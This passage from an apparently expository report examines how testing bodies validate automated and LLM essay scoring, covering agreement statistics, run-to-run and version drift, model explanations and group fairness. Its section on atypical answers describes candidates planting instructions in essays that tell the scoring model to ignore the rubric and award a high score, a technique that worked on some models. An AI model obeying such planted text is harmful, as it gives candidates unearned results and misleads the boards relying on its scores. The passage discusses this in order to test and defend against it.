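GPT-4's scores have a mean of 3.167 and a variance of 0.689, and e-rater's have a mean of 3.529 and a variance of 0.477. Random pairing would give

D(chance) = 0.689 + 0.477 + (3.529 − 3.167)² = 1.297

and so QWK = 1 − 0.596/1.297 = 0.54.

The 97 per cent agreement within a point is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 and e-rater both give mostly 3s and 4s. Pairing their scores at random would put 83 per cent within a point of each other and make 36 per cent match exactly. GPT-4 also scores lower on average, by about half of e-rater's standard deviation. If candidates needed a 4 on this essay, 54.5 per cent would pass under e-rater and 37.4 per cent under GPT-4.

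QWK can also be misleadingly high when candidates differ a lot. Wilkens and colleagues fine-tuned a French relative of BERT to place exam essays on the six-level European scale of language ability, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). Their basic model found the exact level of 57 per cent of the essays, with an average squared error of 0.50. That error is not much smaller than the disagreement of 0.596 between GPT-4 and e-rater, yet the model's QWK was 0.89. The sample had been balanced to represent all six levels well, and the QWK implies a D(chance) of about 4.5, more than three times the TOEFL figure. A testing body whose candidates cluster around the cut score could use the same model, see errors of the same size and get a much lower QWK.

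The French results also show how much a vendor could raise its reported accuracy by leaving out disputed essays. The best model found the exact level for 66 per cent of essays when the two raters agreed, 52 per cent when they were one level apart and 35 per cent when they were two levels apart.

### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds that recur in this literature come from David Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Wilkens and colleagues restate them, there are three:

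- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be at most 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The SMD should be at most 0.15.

Under the framework, testing bodies should also check the quality of the human scores first and simulate how replacing them would change reported results.

The figure of 0.70 is the point at which the machine accounts for about half the variance in human scores, since 0.70² = 0.49. Strictly, this reasoning applies to a correlation, and QWK equals the correlation only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread. Half is also a convention. It does not follow from any calculation of what happens to candidates. If scores are normally distributed and rater and machine each pass half the candidates, they disagree about who passes in a share of cases equal to

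arccos(r) / π

where r is their correlation. At 0.70 this is 25 per cent of candidates, and at 0.90 it is still 14 per cent. Some of these disagreements are the rater's mistakes, but an engine can meet the first threshold and still reach a different verdict from the rater on every fourth candidate.

The thresholds began as working criteria for one engine. David Williamson and colleagues illustrated their framework with e-rater, which ETS uses alongside human raters. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the 0.70 threshold from an ETS evaluation of e-rater on TOEFL essays and apply it to research that includes classroom writing. The number stays the same in both restatements, whatever the stakes. A fixed threshold is hard to reconcile with the case for demanding more evidence when errors do more harm. A threshold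 set for an engine used alongside human raters is also a weak basis for letting an engine score alone.

The first two thresholds catch different failures. If raters agree with each other at 0.95 and the engine agrees with them at 0.72, the engine clears the minimum but agrees with them far less than a second rater would. If raters agree at only 0.60, an engine at 0.52 is nearly as good as a second rater, but neither may be good enough to decide a licence. A board therefore needs to see the agreement between raters next to every figure for the engine. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) introduces a dataset that allows this comparison for England's school exams, with 32,534 double-marked answers to 328 mock-exam questions.

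### GPT-4 against an older engine

Casabianca and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and e-rater with human raters on the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis Core, a basic-skills test for future teachers. They gave GPT-4 the question, the rubric and the response, but no scored examples, and set the temperature to zero. Some responses had a second human rating, which allowed a further comparison.

| | GRE | Praxis | TOEFL |
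|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the QWK comparison | 569 | 357 | 246 |
| QWK, GPT-4 and human rating | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| QWK, e-rater and human rating | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Responses with a second human rating | 275 | 269 | 123 |
| Correlation between the two human raters | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Correlation, GPT-4 and second rater | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Correlation, e-rater and second rater | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

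The older engine agreed more closely with human raters than GPT-4 did on all three tests, as measured by QWK. The comparison favored the older engine, because its designers had trained it to predict human ratings, while GPT-4 had only the rubric. GPT-4 also erred systematically on the GRE and Praxis. Its median score was one point above the human rating for essays that people rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point below for essays they rated 6. On an essay with a cut score of 4, the typical candidate who failed with a 3 from a human rater would have passed with GPT-4's score.

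On TOEFL, GPT-4 predicted the second rater's scores better than the first rater did (0.79 against 0.70). This can happen because both human ratings contain error, which lowers the correlation between them, while a more consistent machine adds less error of its own. If two equally reliable raters correlate at 0.70, even a machine that always gave the true score would correlate with either of them at only √0.70, or about 0.84.

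The average of GPT-4's and e-rater's scores correlated with the second rater at 0.84, which reaches that ceiling and would mean the combined score was already perfect. Chance in a sample of 123 essays is a more likely explanation. On a larger set of 339 TOEFL essays in the same study, GPT-4 correlated with the first human rating at only 0.61 and e-rater at 0.67. With only 123 essays, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.71 to 0.85, and the one around 0.70 from about 0.60 to 0.78.

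Whether GPT-4 passes on TOEFL depends on which threshold a board applies. Its QWK of 0.55 is below the minimum, as is e-rater's 0.60, but on the correlations it is no worse than a second human rater. On Praxis it fails both tests, and averaging its scores with the first rater's lowered the correlation with the second rater's scores from 0.94 to 0.82. Casabianca and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to use GPT-4's scores operationally unless ETS combined them with e-rater's or human scores. They also cautioned that the TOEFL result did not show that the scores agreed for appropriate reasons.

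### What newer studies found

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a single study of it may be unrepresentative anyway. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared generative models with human raters on essays. They recorded QWK for 38 of these studies. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values were below 0.70. They did not calculate an overall average because the studies differed too much. In one study alone, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays.

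GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and scored examples. Li and colleagues treat these findings as impressions because few of the studies varied the model or prompt in a controlled way. Many of the studies tried several prompts or models, and some published only the best result. If a researcher tries 20 prompts that each have a true QWK of 0.60, and each estimate has an independent random error of 0.04, the best estimate will average about 0.67. A board should therefore ask for the result on essays that were not used to choose the prompt.

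More recent models have not settled the matter. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a project led from Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology essays from three British universities. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* adds that 125 students volunteered the 761 essays, all of which had counted towards formal assessments. For the three models combined, the results were these:

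| | Essays | Same degree band as the human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Across all the essays, the models chose the same band as the human markers about 44 per cent of the time. These figures are, if anything, slightly high, because the final analysis included the 153 essays that the researchers had used to choose the best prompts. At Cambridge, QWK was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, whose agreement on such essays is often moderate too. QWK was lower at the other two universities.

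The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains the differences between universities, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. That could explain the differences in agreement on degree bands, because a model that gives everyone a middling mark will often hit the right band in a cohort of similar students. But it does not explain why Cambridge had the highest QWK, since a narrow range lowers QWK, all else being equal. The kind of assessment may matter more, since the Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams and the Manchester Metropolitan ones from coursework. Whatever the cause, a university that relied on the Cambridge result could be badly wrong about its own students.

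All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several points less to essays that a person had marked at 75, and several points more to those marked at 50. OpRaise treats this as a bias in the models, but some of it would appear even with a perfect marker. Suppose the average mark is 62 and 60 per cent of the variance in human marks reflects true differences. Many essays with a human mark of 75 were then marked too generously, and the average true mark of the group is 62 + 0.6 × 13, or about 70. A marker who gave every essay its true mark would seem to undervalue these essays by five points, and would produce marks with only 0.77 times the spread of the human ones (the square root of 0.6). OpRaise's measure of spread, on which 1.0 means as wide as the human marks, ran from 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham down to 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge. An excellent marker could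 produce a spread of 0.82, but 0.47 is hard to explain by error in the human marks alone.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same compression in a different subject. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, under four sets of prompts. The overall marks were often close to the human ones on average, which by itself would give a small SMD, but individual marks differed widely. According to Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), the largest gap between a model's average mark and the human average was 16.1 points, and the gap on a single essay reached 40. Only one person had marked each essay, so we don't know how far two people would have differed, and some of the 40 points may be that person's error.

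The machine did much better in the French certification study, which used a fine-tuned model and a stronger human standard. In the smaller of Wilkens and colleagues' essay sets, each essay had up to 55 raters, so no single rater had much influence on its final level. The best model agreed with that level at a QWK of 0.92 and matched it exactly for 67 per cent of the essays. Two raters picked at random from each essay's pool reached 0.88 and 0.89, and matched the final level exactly for 59 and 65 per cent. The model therefore predicted a large panel's verdict at least as well as one trained person did. This is strong evidence for that model on that exam, but not for a prompted LLM.

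### When the rater and the machine make the same mistake

Even perfect agreement with a large panel shows only that the machine gives the scores the panel would give. If the panel rewards something the test is not meant to measure, the machine can match its scores by rewarding the same thing.

Suppose the licensing board wants to measure reasoning, but its raters are also impressed by fluent prose. Let their ratings be

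H = R + F + E

where R is reasoning, F is fluency and E is rater error. The three are independent, with variances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Now suppose an engine gives full credit for fluency and half credit for reasoning, M = F + R/2, and that its average score equals the raters' average. It would get these results:

| | Second human rater | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| QWK with a human rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
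| Correlation with a human rating | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The engine passes all three thresholds. It agrees with a rater as well as another rater does, its SMD is zero, and its PRMSE is about 0.88. But it is a clearly worse measure of what the board wants to know. PRMSE does not show this because it removes only the errors on which raters differ, so a liking for fluency that all raters share remains part of the "true" score.

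The French study contains a real case of a model relying on a shortcut. Of the 48 text properties examined, the number of language errors correlated most strongly with the levels human raters assigned (−0.79). Spelling is part of what a language test measures, so errors should carry some weight, but the best model seems to have relied on them too much. Raters placed one essay at B1, an intermediate level, for its fluency and sentence structure, while the model placed it at A1 because of its many misspellings. Another writer had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French speaker could read the text easily, but the model handled it badly. Such essays were too rare to have much effect on the model's QWK, which was 0.92.

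OpRaise found a similar dependence in generative models. Their marks rose with essay length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, whereas the human marks were almost unrelated to these features. The comparison with human markers revealed this problem, which a comparison between models would have missed because the three models agreed with each other far better than with the humans. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, so any of them would have met the 0.70 minimum if a university had used another model as its standard.

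### Why agreement is still the first check

Those who rely on agreement can reasonably reply that it was never meant to prove that the human scores are valid, which requires separate evidence. If that evidence is sound and the machine gives the same scores as the raters, the evidence also supports the machine's scores. A board has few other standards to use, since measures of later job performance are delayed and imperfect. OpRaise acknowledges that routine examination marks are imperfect measures of essay quality, but uses them because academic judgement is the socially accepted standard.

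The case for relying on agreement with human raters is even stronger for generative models. Because nobody can trace an LLM's score back to the rubric, Casabianca and colleagues conclude that testing bodies must rely heavily on the link between its scores and human ratings.

The weak point is the assumption that evidence supporting the human scores also supports machine scores that agree with them. In the fluency example, the human scores support some conclusions about reasoning, and the engine agrees with those scores as closely as a second rater does, yet much of that support is lost when the engine does the scoring. The evidence carries over only if the engine reproduces the part of the human score that supports the conclusions, and an overall agreement figure cannot show which part it reproduces.

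Agreement studies are therefore better at showing that an engine is unfit than at showing that it is fit. If raters are consistent and an engine often disagrees with them, as GPT-4 did on Praxis, the board has a strong reason to refuse it. Good agreement is strong evidence against some faults, such as a prompt that leaves out half the rubric, because an engine with that fault would probably have agreed less with the raters. It is almost no evidence against a preference that the raters and the engine share, because an engine with that fault agrees with the raters as well as a sound one does. By the odds rule, the evidence is then about equally likely whether the scores are fit or unfit, and repeating the study with ten thousand more essays of the same kind will not change that.

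A board can make the comparison more demanding by choosing essays whose quality doesn't match their length or spelling, such as short essays with excellent reasoning, long ones with none, and good arguments full of spelling mistakes. David Williamson and colleagues recommend checking whether machine scores relate to scores on other sections of the test in the same way human scores do. This check could work in the fluency example, because the engine's scores would correlate less strongly with a separate test of reasoning than the raters' scores would. Casabianca and colleagues had no scores from other sections to compare, and they list this as a gap in their case for GPT-4.

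## What extra evidence does a generative model need?

A board that validates a feature-based engine on 500 essays can expect the same program, with the same weights, to score next year's candidates. But a generative model that a technology company runs on its own servers may score the same essay differently on two successive days, and the company may replace the model before the next exam. So an agreement figure describes only the scores that one version of the model gave, with one prompt, in the weeks of the study.

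Casabianca and colleagues set out side by side the evidence that testing bodies should collect for human ratings, for older engines and for generative models. Much of it is common to all three, such as a documented link between the rubric and the construct. The list for generative models is the longest, and these are the main additions:

| Evidence | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A written justification for the choice of model, based on trials of several | The model is poorly suited to judging this kind of answer |
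| A record of the prompt, the alternatives tried and any examples or fine-tuning | A change of wording shifts the scores, or the examples represent only some candidates |
| Repeated scoring of the same responses | A candidate's result depends on which run counted |
| Rescoring of a fixed set of responses over time | The provider changes the model and nobody notices that scores have moved |
| Expert review of the model's stated reasons | Scores depend on something outside the rubric |
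| Trials with atypical responses | Off-topic, padded or manipulative answers get scores they do not deserve |

Older scoring engines also need trials with atypical responses, but only an instruction-following model can act on instructions that a candidate has written into an essay.

It makes sense to check repeatability early, because if scores change from run to run, a comparison with human raters covers only one possible set of scores. Coniam and colleagues, whose engine is not generative, put stability in the first phase of their validation programme, before a study with several human raters and another on subgroups.

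### Choosing the model and fixing the prompt

Developers train models for different purposes, and Casabianca and colleagues want testing bodies to explain why their choice suits the task. A medical exam, for instance, might need a model trained on medical text. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models mark 67 Italian psychology essays, and list among them DeepSeek Prover v2, which was built to prove mathematical theorems. That model's results are weak evidence about LLMs in general, and a testing body would struggle to defend using it to mark psychology essays.

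The prompt is as much a part of the scoring engine as the model is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 English school essays. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the order of the models from harshest to most lenient in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but changed it a good deal in English (0.56). A board that tidies the wording of its prompt after validation may therefore change how harshly the engine scores.

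*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a paper for the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, describes using GPT-4o to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers based the prompt on the rubric, calibrated the model with exemplars and used a self-consistency protocol, which normally means comparing several answers to the same question. Chance-corrected agreement with human scores was between 0.731 and 0.754 in three batches. When the researchers took the context out of the prompts and removed human oversight, agreement fell to −0.051, no better than random scoring.

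Because they made both changes together, we cannot tell from the result which one caused the damage. If it was the loss of context, a board can protect itself by fixing the prompt. If it was the loss of oversight, the 0.75 measured a person and a model working together, and a board planning to run the model alone would have no evidence for doing so. The record of how a model was set up should therefore include what people did while it was scoring.

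The scored examples used to tune or prompt a model also need to be documented. Casabianca and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned for an English test only on essays by native Spanish speakers may score other candidates inaccurately, and that a model tuned closely to this year's candidates may do worse on next year's. Examples don't always help, either. After their trial of GPT-4, the researchers added some to the prompt and saw no large improvement.

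### Why the same essay can get different scores

The most obvious cause is sampling. A testing body can usually reduce its effect by lowering the temperature, but *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 does not let users set it.

Hosted models often vary even at a temperature of zero, where sampling plays no part, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes. Part of the reason is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate

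(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the upper line, each 0.004 is too small to change the rounded total, but in the lower line the two are added first and their sum is large enough to change it. Real processors keep more digits but add far more numbers.

Rounding would do no harm if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises the lab's explanation of why they don't. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the processor groups its additions, so an essay's score can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. Successive requests may also go to different processors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the effect on GPT-4.1, whose token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks even though the prompt was always the single letter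 "x".

These fluctuations are small, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "3" a probability of 0.35, the score stays the same. If the probabilities are 0.451 and 0.449, the score can change, and so can the result of the licensing essay. The risk grows if the model writes out its reasons before the score, because one different word early on changes the text it uses to compute everything that follows.

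*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. That study counted any changed word as a difference, so scores would probably vary less often. Casabianca and colleagues tested scoring directly and found that a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent at that temperature, but GPT-4 was not.

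A testing body that runs an open model on its own machines can remove this variation. The software in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) makes outputs repeatable but runs about 34 per cent slower on average, a modest slowdown for a licensing exam. But an essay on the border between 3 and 4 would then get the same arbitrary score every time, and the testing body would still need to know how many candidates have borderline essays.

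### How much scores vary between runs

Two studies that repeated their scoring seem to contradict each other, largely because they used different statistics.

Gaggioli and colleagues had each model mark each essay three times, at a temperature of 0.25. They measured consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the runs rank the essays identically. W ranged from 0 to 0.42, depending on the model and the criterion. Three unrelated rankings without ties would have an average W of 0.33, so even the best result was only slightly better than chance.

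Yet some of the zeros come from models whose marks did not vary. On the relevance of the essay to its topic, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 gave practically everyone the maximum of 6, so the runs agreed but gave no basis for ranking the essays. Claude's total marks, averaged over three runs, all lay between 28 and 30 out of 30, so a change of one mark could move an essay past much of the class. Each model's average error hardly changed from run to run, so a testing body that monitored only averages would have called these models stable.

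The same study found no agreement with the human marks, with QWK between −0.04 and 0.02. The human marks were also bunched, with at least half between 25 and 28, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also could not calculate how well the two human raters agreed, because nobody had recorded who marked which essay.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score 996 short science answers three times each. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs. For the average of three runs, it was between 0.977 and 0.992, close to the maximum of 1. But two GPT runs gave an answer the same score only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for Qianwen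 and 72 per cent for DeepSeek.

Both results are correct. The answers ranged from fully correct to irrelevant, so a little noise between runs barely lowers the intraclass correlation. Requiring identical scores is also strict, since each score was the average of five criteria marked from 0 to 4. A one-point change on one criterion moves the average by 0.2, and GPT's runs differed by 0.24 on average. A difference of that size is harmless in feedback, but Zhao and Li also classified answers as correct if they scored at least 3.0, and an answer that gets 3.0 on one run and 2.8 on the next changes category. A licensing board most needs to know how many candidates would get a different result on another run, which the intraclass correlation doesn't measure.

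Averaging several runs helps less than one might hope. Sunkavalli separated the sources of variation on ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, with the temperature at 0.7. Variation between runs had a variance of 1,877, a standard deviation of 43 points. Models also disagreed persistently about particular essays, with a variance of 3,471, or 59 points. For one run the two together give

√(3,471 + 1,877) = 73 points

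and for the average of three runs

√(3,471 + 1,877/3) = 64 points

However many runs the board pays for, the figure cannot fall below 59. That is before counting each model's general harshness.

### What a model update does to earlier evidence

Sunkavalli's study includes five cases in which a newer model replaced an older one from the same company. The table shows how the average ENEM score changed and how well each version's scores correlated with human scores.

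| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Correlation, older | Correlation, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

None of the correlations with human scores fell, and a company could truthfully have said that Sonnet 4.6 ranked these essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, even though the average score fell by 133 points. The previous Sonnet update had raised scores, so no one could have predicted that this one would lower them. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but the change in scores between versions does not depend on them.

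Rewriting the prompt may not close such a gap. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive models review the same research papers. When told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and asked to match that rate, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 92 per cent of the papers as acceptable and Opus 5.5 rated 12 per cent as acceptable. Marking essays is a different task, but a board that has tuned a prompt to correct one version's leniency should expect to tune it again for the next version.

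Recalibration works better, within limits. Nova Lite scored so low that, with a cut score of 600, 56 per cent of all essays failed on its score but passed on the human score. After Sunkavalli adjusted its scores using 100 human-scored essays, that figure fell to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent now passed on the adjusted score and failed on the human score. The adjustment corrected the average but not the disagreement about individual essays, so about a quarter of the results still differed from the human result.

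Switching to a different model altogether raises the question of how interchangeable models are. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, provide an estimate. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two email replies from an American exam in Chinese, and two trained raters and seven models scored all 120 texts. Generalisability theory splits the variation in scores by source and predicts how reliable the average would be with other numbers of tasks and raters:

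G = V(p) / [V(p) + V(pt)/n + V(pr)/m + V(ptr)/(nm)]

V(p) is the variance due to real differences between students. V(pt) arises because students do better on some tasks than others, V(pr) because raters differ over particular students, and V(ptr) is everything left over. The average covers n tasks and m raters. For the stories, with two tasks and two raters, the results were

humans: 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.093/2 + 0.059/2 + 0.068/4) = 0.75

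models: 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.130/2 + 0.094/2 + 0.311/4) = 0.65

Most of the gap comes from the last term, disagreement about one student's answer to one task. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient for stories and emails combined was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models.

Each machine rater was a different model, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models agreed with each other less than trained people did. On the same story, two models' scores correlated at about 0.54, compared with about 0.75 for two people's scores. These figures do not measure whether one model repeats its own scores. The sample was small, and more recent models might agree better, but a board should not assume that evidence collected on one model covers its replacement.

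A testing body may have to replace its model whether or not it wants to. Casabianca and colleagues point out that customers do not control when hosted models are withdrawn, and conclude that these services are unsuitable for tests that need long-term consistency. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays, so it never scored the English ones. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody can use it to repeat the previous year's scoring.

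Asking the provider for a fixed, dated version reduces the risk of an unannounced change but may not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one case in which a dated version of GPT-4o, used to evaluate other AI agents, strongly influenced their preferences in May 2026 but had no influence in an identical experiment in June. The researchers infer a silent update. They ran only eight repetitions each month and did not study essay scoring, so the result is a reason to check fixed versions but does not prove that they often change.

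After a model update, the board's evidence about the rubric, the questions and the human raters remains valid. Its measurements of the old version (agreement with raters, consistency between runs, resistance to manipulation) support the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike, which the board has to test.

### Rescoring a fixed set of responses

Suppose the average essay score drops this year. The candidates may be weaker or the engine may be scoring more harshly, and the board can't tell which from this year's scores alone. If it also rescores a set of old essays, any change in their scores must come from the scoring. Testing bodies already do this with human raters, a practice called trend scoring, and Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for generative models in every scoring period. They advise updating the set when the candidate population changes, so that the essays still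 represent the people taking the test.

The size of the set determines how small a shift it can reveal. If scores on individual essays change by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of s, the average change over m essays has a standard error of

s / √m

Sunkavalli found values of s between 47 and 104 points. With s = 50 and 20 essays, the standard error is 11 points, so a drop of 133 points would be unmistakable, but a drop of 19 could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points, and a drop of 19 is unlikely to be chance. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time, but the change between the Opus versions needed about 100. All 110,571 scoring requests in the study cost about $460, so cost is no obstacle.

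An average can miss the worst failures, however. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine learning research proposals. They write a model's score as

s = g(w·z + b)

where z stands for its assessments of the separate criteria, w for the weight each one gets, b for general leniency, and g for the conversion to the scoring scale. If an update changes only b, the order of the proposals stays the same and the board can recalibrate. If it changes w, some proposals swap places. No conversion table can undo that, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones, and they need rescoring. If g becomes flat, nearly everything gets the same score, and the board has to withhold the model.

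In the third failure, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the top 30 per cent changed compared with version 3.1. The average score also moved, but a board that corrected it would still have had a model that no longer told good proposals from bad. The failure depended on the task and the wording of the prompt. Version 3.2 could still tell code reviews apart, and paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in the proposal scores.

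Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 scorings of carefully chosen items are enough to identify which kind of change has occurred. They chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data, though the thresholds then gave matching diagnoses for two more pairs of models. A testing body that borrowed the method would need essays from every score level, including many near the cut score, and would have to compare the order and spread of the scores as well as their average.

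### Are a model's reasons evidence of how it scored?

Unlike feature-based engines, a generative model can write a fluent explanation of its score. Casabianca and colleagues recommend that experts check these explanations against the rubric and, where possible, against expert notes on the same responses.

How much an explanation can reveal about a score depends partly on when the model writes it. Each token depends on the text before it, so the reasons can influence the score only if they come first. That order is better, and Casabianca and colleagues cite research in which asking for reasoning improved the accuracy of essay scoring. But it does not guarantee that the score follows from the reasons. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each research proposal but gave almost all of them the same score. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals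 than in the sound ones. An expert who read only its comments would have had no reason to suspect the scores.

In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared seven models' reasons for their scores with those of one human rater on 30 of the Chinese email replies. They converted each explanation into a string of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the strings were, with 1 as identical. For six of the seven models, the reasons were less alike on average when the scores matched, although the paper concludes that they were more alike. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were a point apart. Most of these differences are small, and each average covers at most 19 replies, so the safest reading is that similar reasons had little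 to do with similar scores.

The method may explain this. Two raters who discuss whether a reply answers every question will look alike even if they reach opposite conclusions. Hua and colleagues also removed common words before the comparison, using a standard list that includes "not".

Explanations are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an explanation attributes a lower score to the candidate's informal tone, and tone is not in the rubric, the board has a problem to investigate. If the explanation cites only the rubric, the score may still depend on length. The board can test an explanation more directly by changing the feature it mentions. For example, if the explanation for a score of 3 is that one recommendation lacked a reason, the board can add the reason and see whether the score rises, then add an equally long sentence of no value and see whether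 the score stays the same.

Testing bodies justify using human raters through training, qualification and score monitoring, and rarely through what the raters say about themselves. A generative model needs equivalent checks, and its explanations cannot replace them.

Saliency maps attempt to explain a score without relying on the model's own account. They highlight the words in a response to which the output is most sensitive, usually by calculating how much a tiny change in each word's numerical representation would alter the output. An expert can then judge whether those words are relevant to the construct. Casabianca and colleagues suggest using such maps to investigate why a model and a rater disagree, but they caution that the explanations are not always useful and must themselves be evaluated. A map can show that the word "therefore" affected the score, but not whether the score reflects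 the quality of the argument or only the presence of the word. Calculating a map this way also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as a hosted service generally do not provide.

### Off-topic answers, padding and planted instructions

Some test-takers answer in the wrong language, copy out the question or write about something else. An engine should either pass these responses to a person or give them the right score, usually zero. They are rare in most samples, so an engine can handle them badly and still agree very closely with raters overall. A board therefore has to collect or write enough of them to test the engine on them separately.

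On Zhao and Li's scale from 0 to 4, answers that the dataset labelled irrelevant averaged 1.57 across three models, higher than answers that contradicted the correct one (1.27). The rubric may be partly responsible. Two of its five criteria were staying within the scientific subject and not contradicting the reference answer. An answer with full marks on both and zero on the other three would average 1.6 without answering the question. A testing body can prevent this by requiring an answer to be relevant before it earns any marks.

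The generative models in OpRaise's study gave higher marks to longer essays when human markers did not, a weakness that padding exploits. To test for it, a board can take essays with agreed scores, add paragraphs that repeat earlier points or contribute nothing, and score both versions to check that the padded one does not get a higher mark.

A planted instruction is a sentence in the essay that tells the model to ignore the rubric and award a high score. This can work because the model receives the board's prompt and the candidate's essay as one stretch of text, with no firm barrier between instructions to follow and material to judge. Casabianca and colleagues tried this on several models, and it worked on some. They suggest that fine-tuning on such responses, each scored zero, might help, and that the testing body should then check whether it did.

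If none of n attempts to get past the model succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 failed attempts would suggest a rate under 1 per cent. This estimate holds only if candidates' attempts resemble the ones the board tried. Candidates share what works, and a single wording that gets past the model could spread to thousands of essays by the next exam. The board therefore needs to keep adding new attempts to its test set and rerun the whole set whenever the model or the prompt changes.

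## Do language models score some groups of test takers unfairly?

An engine can give one group of candidates lower scores than their essays deserve even if it agrees closely with raters, gives an essay the same score each time and ignores planted instructions. A small group has little effect on the overall figures, so a board has to check each group separately. Researchers usually compare candidates by race, sex, first language, family income or disability.

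### Gaps in skill and gaps that the scorer adds

A difference in average scores is not in itself a sign of bias. People who started learning English at 15 will on average write weaker English essays than native speakers, and a sound English test should show this. The gap between two groups' machine scores has up to three parts:

machine gap = gap in skill + gap added by raters + gap added by the machine

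Human scores already contain the first two, so subtracting the human gap from the machine gap leaves only the third. If raters underrate a group and the engine has learned to do the same, the subtraction gives zero and the engine looks fair.

The simplest test is to calculate the SMD between machine and human scores for each group. Suppose 1,000 people take the licensing essay and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1:

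| | Candidates | Human average | Machine average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 4.00 | 4.05 | +0.05 |
| Group B | 200 | 3.50 | 3.30 | −0.20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 0 |

The engine has widened the gap between the groups from 0.50 to 0.75, and group B's SMD is beyond the usual limit of 0.15. The overall SMD is still zero because group A is four times as large, so a very small shift in its favour cancels a shift four times as big against group B. Together, the two shifts lower QWK by only about 0.005.

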